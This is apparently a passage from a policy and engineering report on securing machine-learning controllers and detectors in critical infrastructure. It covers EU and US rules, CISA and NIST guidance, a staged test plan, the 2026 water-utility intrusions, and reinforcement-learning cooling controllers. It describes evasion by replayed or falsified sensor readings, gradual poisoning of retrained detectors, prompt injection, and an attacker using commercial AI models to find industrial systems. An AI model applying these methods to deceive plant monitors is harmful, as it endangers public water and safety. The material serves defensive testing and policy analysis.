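Suppose a vendor sells a city's water company a model that sets the pressure at its pumping stations. The model runs on a networked controller, reads gauges across the city, and is meant to save electricity by pumping no harder than necessary. The company has 300 employees, and the state has designated it as critical. The vendor first sells this model in January 2028.

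The vendor cannot use the exclusion for performance optimisation to argue that the model is not a safety component, because the model's failure would endanger health and safety. If the water pressure is too high, a main may burst. If it is too low, dirty groundwater can enter leaking pipes, and firefighters may run short of water.

The vendor has a stronger case that the model is not high-risk if a separate device keeps the pressure within safe limits whatever the model does, since the draft guidelines take such backups into account. Recital 55 also describes safety components as not needed for the infrastructure to function, which fits an alarm better than a controller. But the amended article carries more legal weight than the recital or the guidelines, so the vendor would be wise to treat the model as high-risk unless independent limits prevent both dangers. The duties below assume that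 the model is high-risk.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Water company | Manage cyber risks, including suppliers, and report significant incidents | National law, due by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Vendor | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, provider's duties | Vendor | Meet Article 15, assess the model and monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027 |
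| AI Act, user's duties | Water company | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the model and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Vendor | Design a secure product and supply updates | 11 December 2027 |

If the vendor had first sold the same model in 2026, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply only after a significant redesign, or from August 2030 if the model was intended for a public authority. The Cyber Resilience Act's main design duties would not apply to units sold before 11 December 2027 unless the vendor substantially modified them later. NIS2 would still apply in full to the water company.

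If the company developed the model itself, it would be the provider under the AI Act and would have to carry out the conformity assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act would not cover the model, because the company would not be placing it on the market.

The dates also change if the model is built into a pump as a safety component. The 2026 amendment moved most AI requirements for machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

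Now suppose an intruder falsifies a gauge at the edge of the city to show 2 bar instead of 3. The model raises the pressure to compensate, and an old main bursts and floods a street. The water company must send its early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If the flood causes serious harm to property, the vendor has up to 15 days to report it under the AI Act, or two days if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor may also have to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the model's reliance on a false reading counts as one.

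Retraining divides the responsibility further. If the model is retrained every week on data from the company's historian, the vendor is responsible for the retraining procedure and the company for the security of the archived data. An intruder who gradually falsifies the gauge readings could corrupt the model without breaking into the vendor's retraining system or the company's archive. To detect this, the vendor needs independent pressure measurements to compare with the gauge readings, and the company needs to test each new version before using it. Their contract would have to give the vendor access to those measurements and let the company reject an update.

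## Voluntary guidance: the nine-agency principles and the NIST drafts

European and North American law sets duties for many operators and vendors but does not specify how they should test a model against false data. Government agencies have tried to address this with advice. In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published principles for using AI in operational technology. The principles cover machine learning, language models and software agents. They are voluntary and do not replace existing legal duties.

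The agencies first advise operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job. In their example, a fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. The company must protect the data, log any access to it and keep false alarms rare. The agencies list only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the model to overlook a failing part, so a real company should also plan for missed failures. For instance, it could keep an alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit, whatever the model predicts.

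### Keeping the model out of the control network

A model that analyses plant data often runs on an office server or in a vendor's cloud. If the model can log in to the plant at any time to fetch readings, an intruder who takes over the server can use the same connection. CISA recommends a push-based design, in which the plant sends out the required data and allows no standing connection from outside.

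Suppose a model predicts when pump bearings will wear out. Once an hour, the plant's data historian copies vibration and temperature readings over a one-way link to a staging server between the plant and office networks. The model reads the readings there, and a maintenance planner receives its predictions as a list of suggested repairs. An intruder in the vendor's cloud could falsify the list but could not use the link to send a command to a pump.

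The agencies suggest sending only the summaries or measurements that the model requires. Flow rates and pressures can reveal how a plant operates, and a model trained on them may retain traces of them long afterwards. Network and logic diagrams are even more sensitive because they remain useful to an attacker for years.

Pushing data out of the plant does not stop false readings from reaching the model, because they are sent out with the rest of the data. It also suits only models that give advice, because a model that sets a pump's speed needs a way to send commands back.

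### Human approval of active control

CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI when no person is in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If a model only makes recommendations, operators can handle them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If the model updates control logic, the agencies suggest adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's operating state.

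Some control loops repeat many times a second, so nobody could approve every command. An engineer could instead approve a range of settings. For example, the model might set a pump to any speed between 50% and 70% of the maximum, but the engineer would have to approve any speed outside that range.

Human approval helps only if the person can tell when the model is wrong. In the concealment attack by Erba and colleagues, the false readings pass through the SCADA system, so operators would see them on their screens. CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or what they see and hear themselves.

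### Fail-safe design

A fail-safe system moves the plant to a safe condition when a component fails. CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and that operators decide in advance when to switch. They should also add the AI model's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their safety and incident-response procedures.

The agencies do not prescribe a design, but for a model that sets the speed of a pump filling a tank, the fallback might work like this:

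1. The model sends a speed to the PLC.
2. The PLC compares it with fixed limits and with the previous speed, to catch values that are too high or change too suddenly.
3. The PLC also checks whether the level sensor agrees with a separate float switch near the top of the tank.
4. If either check fails, the PLC ignores the model, returns to a simple set-point rule and alerts the operators.
5. If the water keeps rising, a second, higher float switch cuts the pump's power directly, even if an intruder controls the PLC.

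The hardest decision is what should trigger the fallback. CISA suggests reverting when the model's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds, but a model under attack may appear to be working normally, so at least one trigger must be independent of the model and its data, like the second float switch. An intruder might also trigger fallbacks on purpose. This does little harm if the simple rule is safe, but after several false alarms the staff may be tempted to turn the checks off.

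The safe condition also differs between processes. Stopping a pump protects a tank that is about to overflow but could leave fire hydrants without water. And staff must still know how to run the equipment manually, a skill that CISA warns they may lose if they rely heavily on AI.

### What to demand from vendors

Some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to demand:

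- details of every AI feature and where its model runs
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use and store the plant's data
- where possible, a version that runs without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud
- the ability to turn AI features on and off

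The warning about improper advice covers more than ordinary vulnerability disclosure. A model that does not detect one type of pump failure may contain no programming error, so a vendor might otherwise decide it had nothing to report.

The bill of materials is less useful for judging a model. CISA sets the same minimum contents for AI as for other software, so a vendor could meet them without describing the training data. A G7 working group has discussed additional entries for AI systems. The agencies' list also omits advance notice of a new model version, so a buyer would have to add that to the contract.

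### Language models and safety decisions

Some of CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They can produce plausible but false answers. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so a model may answer the same question differently each time, and one successful test is weak evidence that it is reliable. An attacker can also cause wrong answers deliberately through prompt injection.

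The advice allows assistants that summarise logs or draft work orders, but these can influence safety decisions too. If an assistant leaves a stuck relief valve out of its summary of a shift log, an engineer who reads only the summary might approve a start-up without knowing about the valve. A plant could reduce this risk by requiring engineers to read the original log before making any decision that affects safety.

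### Testing and compliance

CISA recommends that operators test a model in stages, starting on separate test equipment, where rough simulations let them work quickly. They then move to more realistic systems that are not in service, including some real hardware, and only after that to the live plant. Virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not matter, but they are less useful for testing attacks on a physical process, where the tester needs to know how a tank or pump would respond.

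These stages could reveal that a model responds too slowly or conflicts with other equipment. But in their section on testing, the agencies name no attacks and set no pass marks. Elsewhere, they recommend regular red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and threat models that include adversarial inputs and data poisoning. Each operator still has to decide which attacks to try and what result is acceptable.

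The agencies advise operators to keep refining models with new plant data to reduce errors, although this could make poisoning easier. They also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, but a gradually poisoned detector could pass if the simulation contained no staged attacks.

Operators may also struggle to prove they comply with existing rules. According to CISA, current international AI standards are mainly for IT, auditors may be unable to trace a model's decisions, and AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require. The agencies mention three AI security documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but leave operators to judge how well these apply to OT. Tools that explain a model's reasoning might help auditors, but the agencies say it is unclear whether they are adequate for OT.

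### NIST's drafts

NIST is preparing a profile that will apply its general AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined the plan in April in a short concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. They intend the profile to emphasise resistance to adversarial attacks at every stage of a model's life, as well as rigorous testing, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation. They also want it to take account of old equipment and limited resources.

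One of their examples is a plant monitor that can resist adversarial input. Engineers also watch for changes that take it outside the conditions in which they verified it. Watching for such changes would have helped on SWaT, where drift caused many false alarms. Another example is an optimiser that loses performance gradually in adverse conditions and alerts its supervisors.

The concept note contains no specific tests or limits, and as of early December 2026 it appears to be the latest public version. Operators and suppliers can join a group that gives feedback on the work, according to NIST's web page *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

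NIST is also revising its 2023 guide to OT security. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in January, proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and behavioural anomaly detection. NIST released the draft on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November. The draft covers more kinds of OT, including water systems and building automation, and gives more advice on asset management and network monitoring. NIST's summary of the changes does not mention AI or machine learning, so it is unclear from the summary how far the agency carried out its January proposal. The advice on monitoring may still apply to learned detectors.

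The broader *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of organisations and divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A plant's anomaly detector falls under the first two because it is used for defence and may itself be attacked. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026. It is also developing sets of specific security controls for AI systems, which operators may find easier to apply than a general profile.

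### An example test plan for a water plant's detector

Until NIST completes these documents, operators have to turn general advice into tests. The table below gives an example for an autoencoder that monitors 40 sensors at a water treatment plant, receives readings every second from five PLCs, and is retrained every month. The second column lists CISA's advice, and the third lists inferences from the published attacks.

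| Step | From the guidance | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List AI components and everything that relies on them | Record the model's version, alarm threshold and training dates, and the PLC and network route for each sensor |
| Copy | Test on separate infrastructure first | Protect the copy as strictly as the original |
| Evasion | Have testers act as attackers | Try to hide ten staged faults through each PLC in turn |
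| Poisoning | Include poisoning in the threat model | Corrupt the copy's training data over 12 rounds of retraining |
| Pass mark | Know the expected rates of missed events and false alarms | Require an alarm early enough for staff to act, or independent protection |
| Fallback | Prepare ways to bypass the model | Turn it off during a drill and check that staff can manage |
| Log | Record times, inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs | Add the model version and each sensor's error, and keep a copy off the plant network |
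| Retest | Validate regularly and before deployment | Repeat the staged faults after every retraining |

The copy needs protection because an intruder who had it and recordings of normal operation would have most of what a white-box attack requires. CISA also advises against exposing live plant data in test environments, but realistic tests are difficult without that data.

For the evasion tests, engineers use a simulator to stage ten faults, such as an overflowing tank or an overdose of chlorine. They first confirm that the detector catches each fault when nobody hides it. They try to hide it in three ways: replaying old readings, passing the readings through a separately trained autoencoder, and using full knowledge of the detector to search for false values. Ten faults, five PLCs and three methods make 150 runs. Another 30 runs give the attacker all 40 sensors, to represent an intruder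 on the link to the detector.

The detector's pass mark depends on how much time staff have to respond. Suppose a tank overflows 45 minutes after a valve sticks open, and someone needs 15 minutes to confirm the problem and close the valve by hand. The detector passes if it raises the alarm within 30 minutes. If it fails in any run, the plant can still pass, provided an independent device prevents the damage, such as the float switch that cuts the pump's power. An average across all runs would be misleading because an intruder can choose the weakest PLC. Replaying readings from all 40 sensors will probably defeat the detector every time, so those runs mainly test the independent protection.

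The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, which CISA recommends comparing with the frequency of real events. If the detector classifies the process once a minute and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal minutes, it produces about 2,600 false alarms a year. With ten real faults a year and one alarm for each, only about one alarm in 260 would be real. Reducing false alarms to one a week would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. A higher alarm threshold could achieve this but would let an intruder manipulate more without triggering an alarm, so engineers should run the evasion tests at the threshold they intend to use.

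In the poisoning test, engineers falsify one sensor's readings, keeping the error just below the alarm threshold, then retrain the copy. They repeat this 12 times to represent a year of updates. After each round, they check that the copy still catches the staged faults and that its alarm threshold is within 10% of the original. If the threshold rose by 5% each time, it would fail this check in the second round, when the total increase reached 10.25%. If the engineers compared each version only with the previous one, every round would pass, and after a year the threshold would be 80% higher. The retraining procedure passes if its checks reject the corrupted model before the model stops detecting the planned attack.

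Logging everything takes little storage. Forty sensors read once a second produce about 3.5 million readings a day, which take up less than 30 megabytes at eight bytes each. Testing costs more than logging because many plants would have to hire someone to program the attacks. Once engineers have automated the staged faults, they can repeat them every month. They could run the full set of attacks once a year and whenever a vendor changes the model, the plant replaces a PLC, or researchers publish a relevant new attack.

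### Whether operators follow voluntary guidance

No public survey appears to show how many operators follow the nine-agency principles. An expert quoted in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* thought industrial use of AI was still limited but that security controls were not keeping pace. Lee (2026) likewise argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that adoption is outpacing security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company, so he has a commercial interest in persuading operators of this.

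A year after the agencies published their principles, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that US infrastructure operators were still adopting AI faster than they could manage the risks. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, compares the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since.

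Pendleton and colleagues propose remedies based on established ways of reducing the risks of new technology. They urge federal and state governments and companies to act before changes become too difficult and expensive. They also expect AI to replace some workers, which would leave fewer people able to intervene when something goes wrong. The comparison with the internet is a good argument for acting early, but it does not show that advice alone would be enough.

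Earlier experience suggests that operators may not follow voluntary guidance. North American electricity companies violated their voluntary standards before the 2003 blackout. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many devices affected by recent attacks on US water systems should not have been online, or had default passwords or none. Advice to change default passwords is much older and simpler than advice on testing models, so an operator who has not followed it is unlikely to test a detector for poisoning.

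Voluntary guidance can have more effect when a large customer or a regulator adopts it. For example, a big utility could put CISA's list of vendor disclosures into its contracts. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use NIST's Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for judging companies' cybersecurity. Agencies can also revise guidance much faster than binding rules.

According to Greig, the Operational Technology (OT) Cybersecurity Coalition asked CISA in October 2026 to set mandatory OT security rules for federal agencies. In November, the coalition published 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

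*AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses how a White House executive order on AI could reshape cybersecurity, funding and security standards for essential services. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself make a city water department test its detector. A regulator needs authority under federal or state law to require that.

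## Small water utilities: frequent attacks and little supervision

Small water utilities are among the operators least likely to test a detector for poisoning, and many suffered intrusions in 2026. The intruders exploited much simpler weaknesses than those in a learned model.

### The attacks of 2026

In April, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026), the FBI, CISA and NSA warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting OT at American water systems. The United States had been at war with Iran since February. A larger wave of attacks began in late July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states by 30 July. Five days later, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) put the number at 12 or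 more.

Counts of victims vary. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), CISA saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed systems in July. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) gives figures that CSIS, a Washington research institute, compiled from public reports, including 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia. Greig reported that by October the OT Cyber Coalition was referring to hundreds of water systems. The larger totals may include systems that attackers targeted but did not disrupt.

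The intruders reached PLCs connected directly to the internet, most often through a cellular modem. They then locked the staff out and cut the PLCs off from the utility's network. Many of the devices had default passwords or none, and nothing separated them from the rest of the network. CISA (2026) warned that even utilities with mature security should check their connections, because a vendor or contractor may have installed a modem that is not listed in any inventory.

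In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, the attack shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). The water tower supplied residents while staff restored a backup, and the plant restarted within about 90 minutes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Plymouth, also in Minnesota, lost several controllers that track water levels, pressure and pumps, but its water supply continued.

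The attacks also affected larger utilities. According to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*, pressure fell at the Clayton County Water Authority in Georgia, which serves 300,000 people, and the utility told customers to boil their water until it restored service a few hours later. Utilities also reported flooding to the FBI. By 10 August nobody had reported a major problem with drinking water safety, which CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* attributes to the utilities' quick switch to manual control and backup water.

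US intelligence agencies are confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the July attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). As of 10 August, the government had not formally blamed Iran, partly because officials still disagreed about which group within the corps was responsible. President Trump said he did not think Iran was the culprit and blamed the states. CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the corps, claimed responsibility. Its claim alone is weak evidence because Iranian groups often exaggerate their attacks, but the methods used in July resemble those of earlier attacks that US agencies attributed to Iran.

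### Assessments that utilities certify themselves

Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its computers and automated equipment, and prepare an emergency plan. It must do both again every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that utilities certify their own assessments and send the certificates to EPA. The law sets no specific cybersecurity standards for the assessments.

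The assessment is voluntary for community water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, which make up roughly 40,000 of the approximately 49,500 systems (81%). These small systems supply only 7% of the people who use community water systems, which is why Congress concentrated on the larger ones. Braham is small enough to be exempt, but utilities the size of Clayton County's had to renew their certificates by 31 March 2025, according to Tenable's *What water utilities need to know about cybersecurity compliance*. The deadline for systems serving 3,301 to 49,999 people was 30 June 2026, about four weeks before the attacks.

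Checks on the larger systems have found many problems. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. That figure may overstate the national rate if EPA tended to inspect utilities it already suspected. In the same year, EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 (about 9%), which together serve 26.6 million people.

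Sewage plants have no equivalent federal duty. Hinchman (2026), of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, told Congress in May in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that EPA had identified this gap and the one for small drinking water systems, and had found that its legal powers to close them were limited. He also warned that proposed cuts to CISA could reduce the help available to utilities. The 2027 budget request would cut CISA's work with infrastructure owners and other agencies by about 65%.

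### The inspections that EPA withdrew

In March 2023 EPA told state officials in a memo to examine the cybersecurity of operational technology (OT) when they inspected drinking water systems. The officials already inspected the systems' pumps, tanks and treatment equipment every three years. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, as did industry groups including the American Water Works Association. They argued that EPA had exceeded its authority, had not consulted the public and was burdening small towns. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and EPA withdrew it that October.

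A three-year inspection cycle that began in March 2023 would have reached most drinking water systems by the spring of 2026, a few months before the attacks, whose victims included a utility in Arkansas. Gus Serino, a consultant on control system security, told the Inquirer that the inspection requirement would have removed most of the easy targets at little expense. An inspector with a checklist would plausibly have noticed a controller with no password. An undocumented modem would have been harder to find, and the inspections would not have covered sewage plants.

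Indiana, Maryland and New York have their own laws requiring water systems to assess cyber risks, and in August the authorities knew of no victims in those states. This is only slight evidence that the laws work, because if 12 of the 50 states had been hit at random, there would have been about a 43% chance that all three escaped.

Some utilities also protected themselves without being required to. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, keeps its control system off the internet, and its utilities director has refused repeated advice to connect it.

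### New rules and proposals in 2026

New York adopted binding cybersecurity rules for sewage plants in March 2026, covering incident reporting and access control. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require companies to report significant incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA completes the detailed rules. Tenable, which sells security software to utilities, expects those rules to cover water systems. But Senator Schiff's office maintains in its *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) that the law exempts water systems owned by state and local governments, which are the vast majority.

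Congress had three main proposals before it in August.

| Proposal | Approach | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | EPA sets standards and inspects a sample of utilities each year | Senators Schiff and Klobuchar introduced it on 10 August |
| Representative Crawford's bill | An independent body writes minimum requirements under EPA's oversight | The American Water Works Association supports it |
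| Water Resources Development Act | Grants and training for cybersecurity | A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July |

Schiff's bill would let EPA order a utility to correct serious weaknesses. Inspectors could read the cybersecurity part of the utility's assessment instead of relying on a certificate. The bill would also add $600 million to two existing funds to pay for improvements. The yearly sample would be more useful for measuring the condition of the sector than for protecting any one town, because if EPA inspected 500 of the country's 144,000 public water systems each year, a given system would be inspected about once every 288 years on average.

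Crawford's bill follows the model of NERC and FERC in the electricity industry. The Congressional Research Service questions the comparison, because a failure on the grid can spread across several states while a failed water plant affects only its own community. But water utilities share suppliers. The FBI found similar network arrangements, set up by outside companies, at several of the July victims, so one contractor's mistake may expose many towns.

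The water association now supports minimum requirements, a change from 2023, when it went to court. Opposition in Congress may be harder to overcome. Senator Capito, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, called the attacks frightening but argued that utilities needed more resources.

The OT Cyber Coalition's 18 recommendations of November cover basic cybersecurity, AI for defence, and resilience during disruptions. They include more money for poorly funded operators and better protection for old equipment that no longer receives security updates. In an article on the recommendations, The IT Nerd (2026) quotes the security consultant John Strand, who thinks the advice is excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He points out that operators often cannot replace or even isolate old control equipment without interrupting the service.

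Neither Tenable's description of New York's rules nor the summary of Schiff's bill mentions machine learning models. A rule on passwords and remote access would still protect a model indirectly.

### Models inside vendors' products

There seems to be no public count of small utilities that use machine learning. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that differences in resources greatly affect which operators can adopt AI and manage its risks. A town that cannot afford a security specialist is unlikely to hire someone to train models. It is more likely to get a model built into something it buys, such as a pump controller, a leak alarm or a cloud service that forecasts demand.

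EPA notes that small utilities that outsource their technology support may need the provider's help even with measures as basic as changing default passwords. Attackers can also breach suppliers, as happened to Micro-Comm, which serves the water sector. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*, the company advised customers to change their passwords as a precaution and said the FBI considered the attack opportunistic.

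Suppose a town of 1,500 people pays for a cloud service that reads its tank level and flow meters, forecasts demand and warns of leaks. The town has one operator, who visits the pumping station every morning. An intruder falsifies the readings so that the service misses a leak or schedules too little pumping. Several people might notice, but each sees only part of what is happening.

| Who | What they might notice | What they would probably miss |
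|---|---|---|
| Operator | A low tank or a wet road during a visit | A missing warning between visits |
| Vendor | Results that differ from those of similar towns | False readings that look ordinary, or a bad update that affects every town at once |
| State inspector | Worn pumps and faulty treatment equipment | Changes to software |
| EPA | Violations of drinking water limits that the town reports | Anything about the model, since the town does not have to assess its cyber risks |
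| Customers | Low pressure or a strange taste | Contamination without taste or smell |

The operator is the best safeguard in this example because they can look at the tank. This safeguard weakens if the town uses the service to justify fewer visits. The vendor has more expertise but would need an independent reading from the town to detect false figures that are consistent with each other.

In the July attacks, at least one organisation noticed that the ladder logic in its controllers no longer matched across several sites, and discovered that someone had modified the programs. A small utility could similarly check a model file by comparing its hash with the correct one, but only if the vendor supplied it.

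Following federal advice to take controllers off the public internet may also interrupt a cloud model. CISA recommends sending remote connections through a protected gateway, which would let the service continue. A utility that does not know which of its products depend on a connection may find out only when one stops working.

### Whether attackers need to deceive a model

An attacker who can control a pump through an unprotected modem has little reason to study the town's anomaly detector. CSIS describes the July attacks as unsophisticated and opportunistic, intended to cause fear as well as disruption. Intruders who want publicity do not need to hide the attack, and operators can tell without a model that they are locked out of a controller.

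Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make a broader version of this argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Gradients are the slopes that the fast gradient sign method uses. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), these researchers, who came from both industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to deceive a model.

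*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons why gradient-based attacks are impractical against software that looks for intruders in network traffic. An outsider normally cannot see the model's internal parameters, and the software is not designed to answer an outsider's queries. The measurements it uses depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. All three reasons also apply to a detector in a water plant.

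The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because an attacker can deceive a model without calculating anything. The 2026 paper describes simple changes, made with no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps those that work best, but this requires feedback from the model, which a plant detector seldom gives an outsider. Replaying old readings requires neither gradients nor feedback, and it worked in the laboratory when the intruder controlled every sensor.

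There appears to be no public record of an attack on a learned model in an operating plant. The federal notices on the July attacks do not mention one. Stuxnet deceived human operators, and the later attacks in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia targeted ordinary software and equipment.

This absence would be more convincing if utilities had to report incidents and could recognise attacks on models. Hinchman told Congress that the full number of cyber incidents in the sector was unknown because national reporting rules were still unfinished. A successful evasion triggers no alarm, and a utility might record the result as a stuck valve or a faulty gauge. Even so, the reason for the absence is probably that few plants have depended on a model enough to make it worth attacking, and attackers have had easier routes.

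For a small utility, replacing default passwords therefore comes first, because it will protect the town more than testing the leak detector against falsified data. The objection is weaker for a large utility that has already closed the easy routes, or when an intruder wants to stay hidden for months. It also depends on the skill needed for harder attacks remaining scarce.

### AI as a source of expertise

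Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One of the victims was a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that investigators recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, so the evidence that they used AI is unusually direct. According to SecurityWeek, the models had a central role.

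Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attacker entered the utility's office network in January and tried but failed to reach the OT network. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, Dragos still considers the case important because AI helped the attacker recognise industrial systems, though the attacker showed no sign of deep expertise in them.

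The need for that expertise has been one of the main obstacles to physical attacks. An attacker once needed an experienced engineer, or months inside the plant, to learn how its readings depend on one another. If an AI model can explain the process from stolen manuals and recorded readings, a less skilled group might attempt such an attack. The model could also make it easier to write a program that searches for false readings a detector won't flag.

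The Mexican case supports only the first part of this reasoning. AI helped the attacker find industrial equipment, but the attacker never controlled that equipment and did not attack a learned model. An attacker would still need access to the right sensors, and as models get better at explaining a plant, they also become more useful to its defenders. Small utilities may benefit least from this help, because someone has to set up the defence and respond to its warnings.

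Easier access to expertise will probably increase the number of simple attacks before it makes attacks on models common. The OT Cyber Coalition's November report cites CISA warnings that attackers already use AI-generated programs against industrial controllers, but still exploit familiar weaknesses such as internet exposure and outdated software. Utilities therefore gain most from measures that work however the intruder gets in, such as clean backups of controller programs and staff who can run the plant by hand. The coalition also cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

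## Buildings and home energy: learned controllers outside the strict rules

In a growing number of data centres, warehouses and homes, a learned model changes the cooling or charges a battery without anyone approving the setting, whereas a small water utility usually has an operator who can go and look at the tank. Few of these learned controllers come under rules as strict as those for nuclear plants or the high-voltage grid.

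### Who uses learned controllers in 2026

After the servers, cooling uses the most energy and water in a data centre, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Meta trains a model in a simulator to choose the cooling settings. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes the method as no longer an experiment. In a pilot at one data centre, the method cut supply fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Phaidra's *News & announcements* lists a March 2026 project with CoreWeave and Applied Digital in which AI controls the liquid cooling of Nvidia processors.

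Other companies use learned controllers in ordinary buildings. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports energy savings of nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, where software from BrainBox AI runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning autonomously. The companies planned to extend the software to more than 30 sites and to start trials in grocery stores in 2026.

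Energy companies combine home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps into virtual power plants, which software coordinates to act like one power station. Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) counted more than 270,000 devices in the company's car-charging fleet in March 2025, with 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of controllable load. By July, Kraken (2025) was using AI to coordinate over 500,000 household devices. Kraken's *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) put the company's household capacity at 2.5 GW in December.

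Assistants built on language models can also operate household devices. Google's Gemini, for example, can switch on a boiler or open a motorised window if the owner has connected it.

### How a model learns to control equipment

Meta's model learns by reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method that trained the attacker on the liquid-mixing test bed. At each step it receives an observation s, such as the room temperature, the weather and the server load. It chooses an action a, such as a fan speed, and then receives a reward r, a number that is higher for better results. For a cooling system, the reward might fall a little with every kilowatt-hour used and fall sharply when a server gets too hot.

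The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, π, so a = π(s). Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so early rewards count a little more than late ones. Many methods also learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the program takes action a in condition s and acts well afterwards.

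Trial and error on real chillers could damage them, so Meta trains its model in the simulator, which represents the weather, the server load and the cooling equipment. A program can also learn from old records or on the live system. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) explain in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this appeals to building managers because conventional methods of finding the best settings require a mathematical model of the building, and few buildings have a usable one.

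### How a false observation produces a bad action

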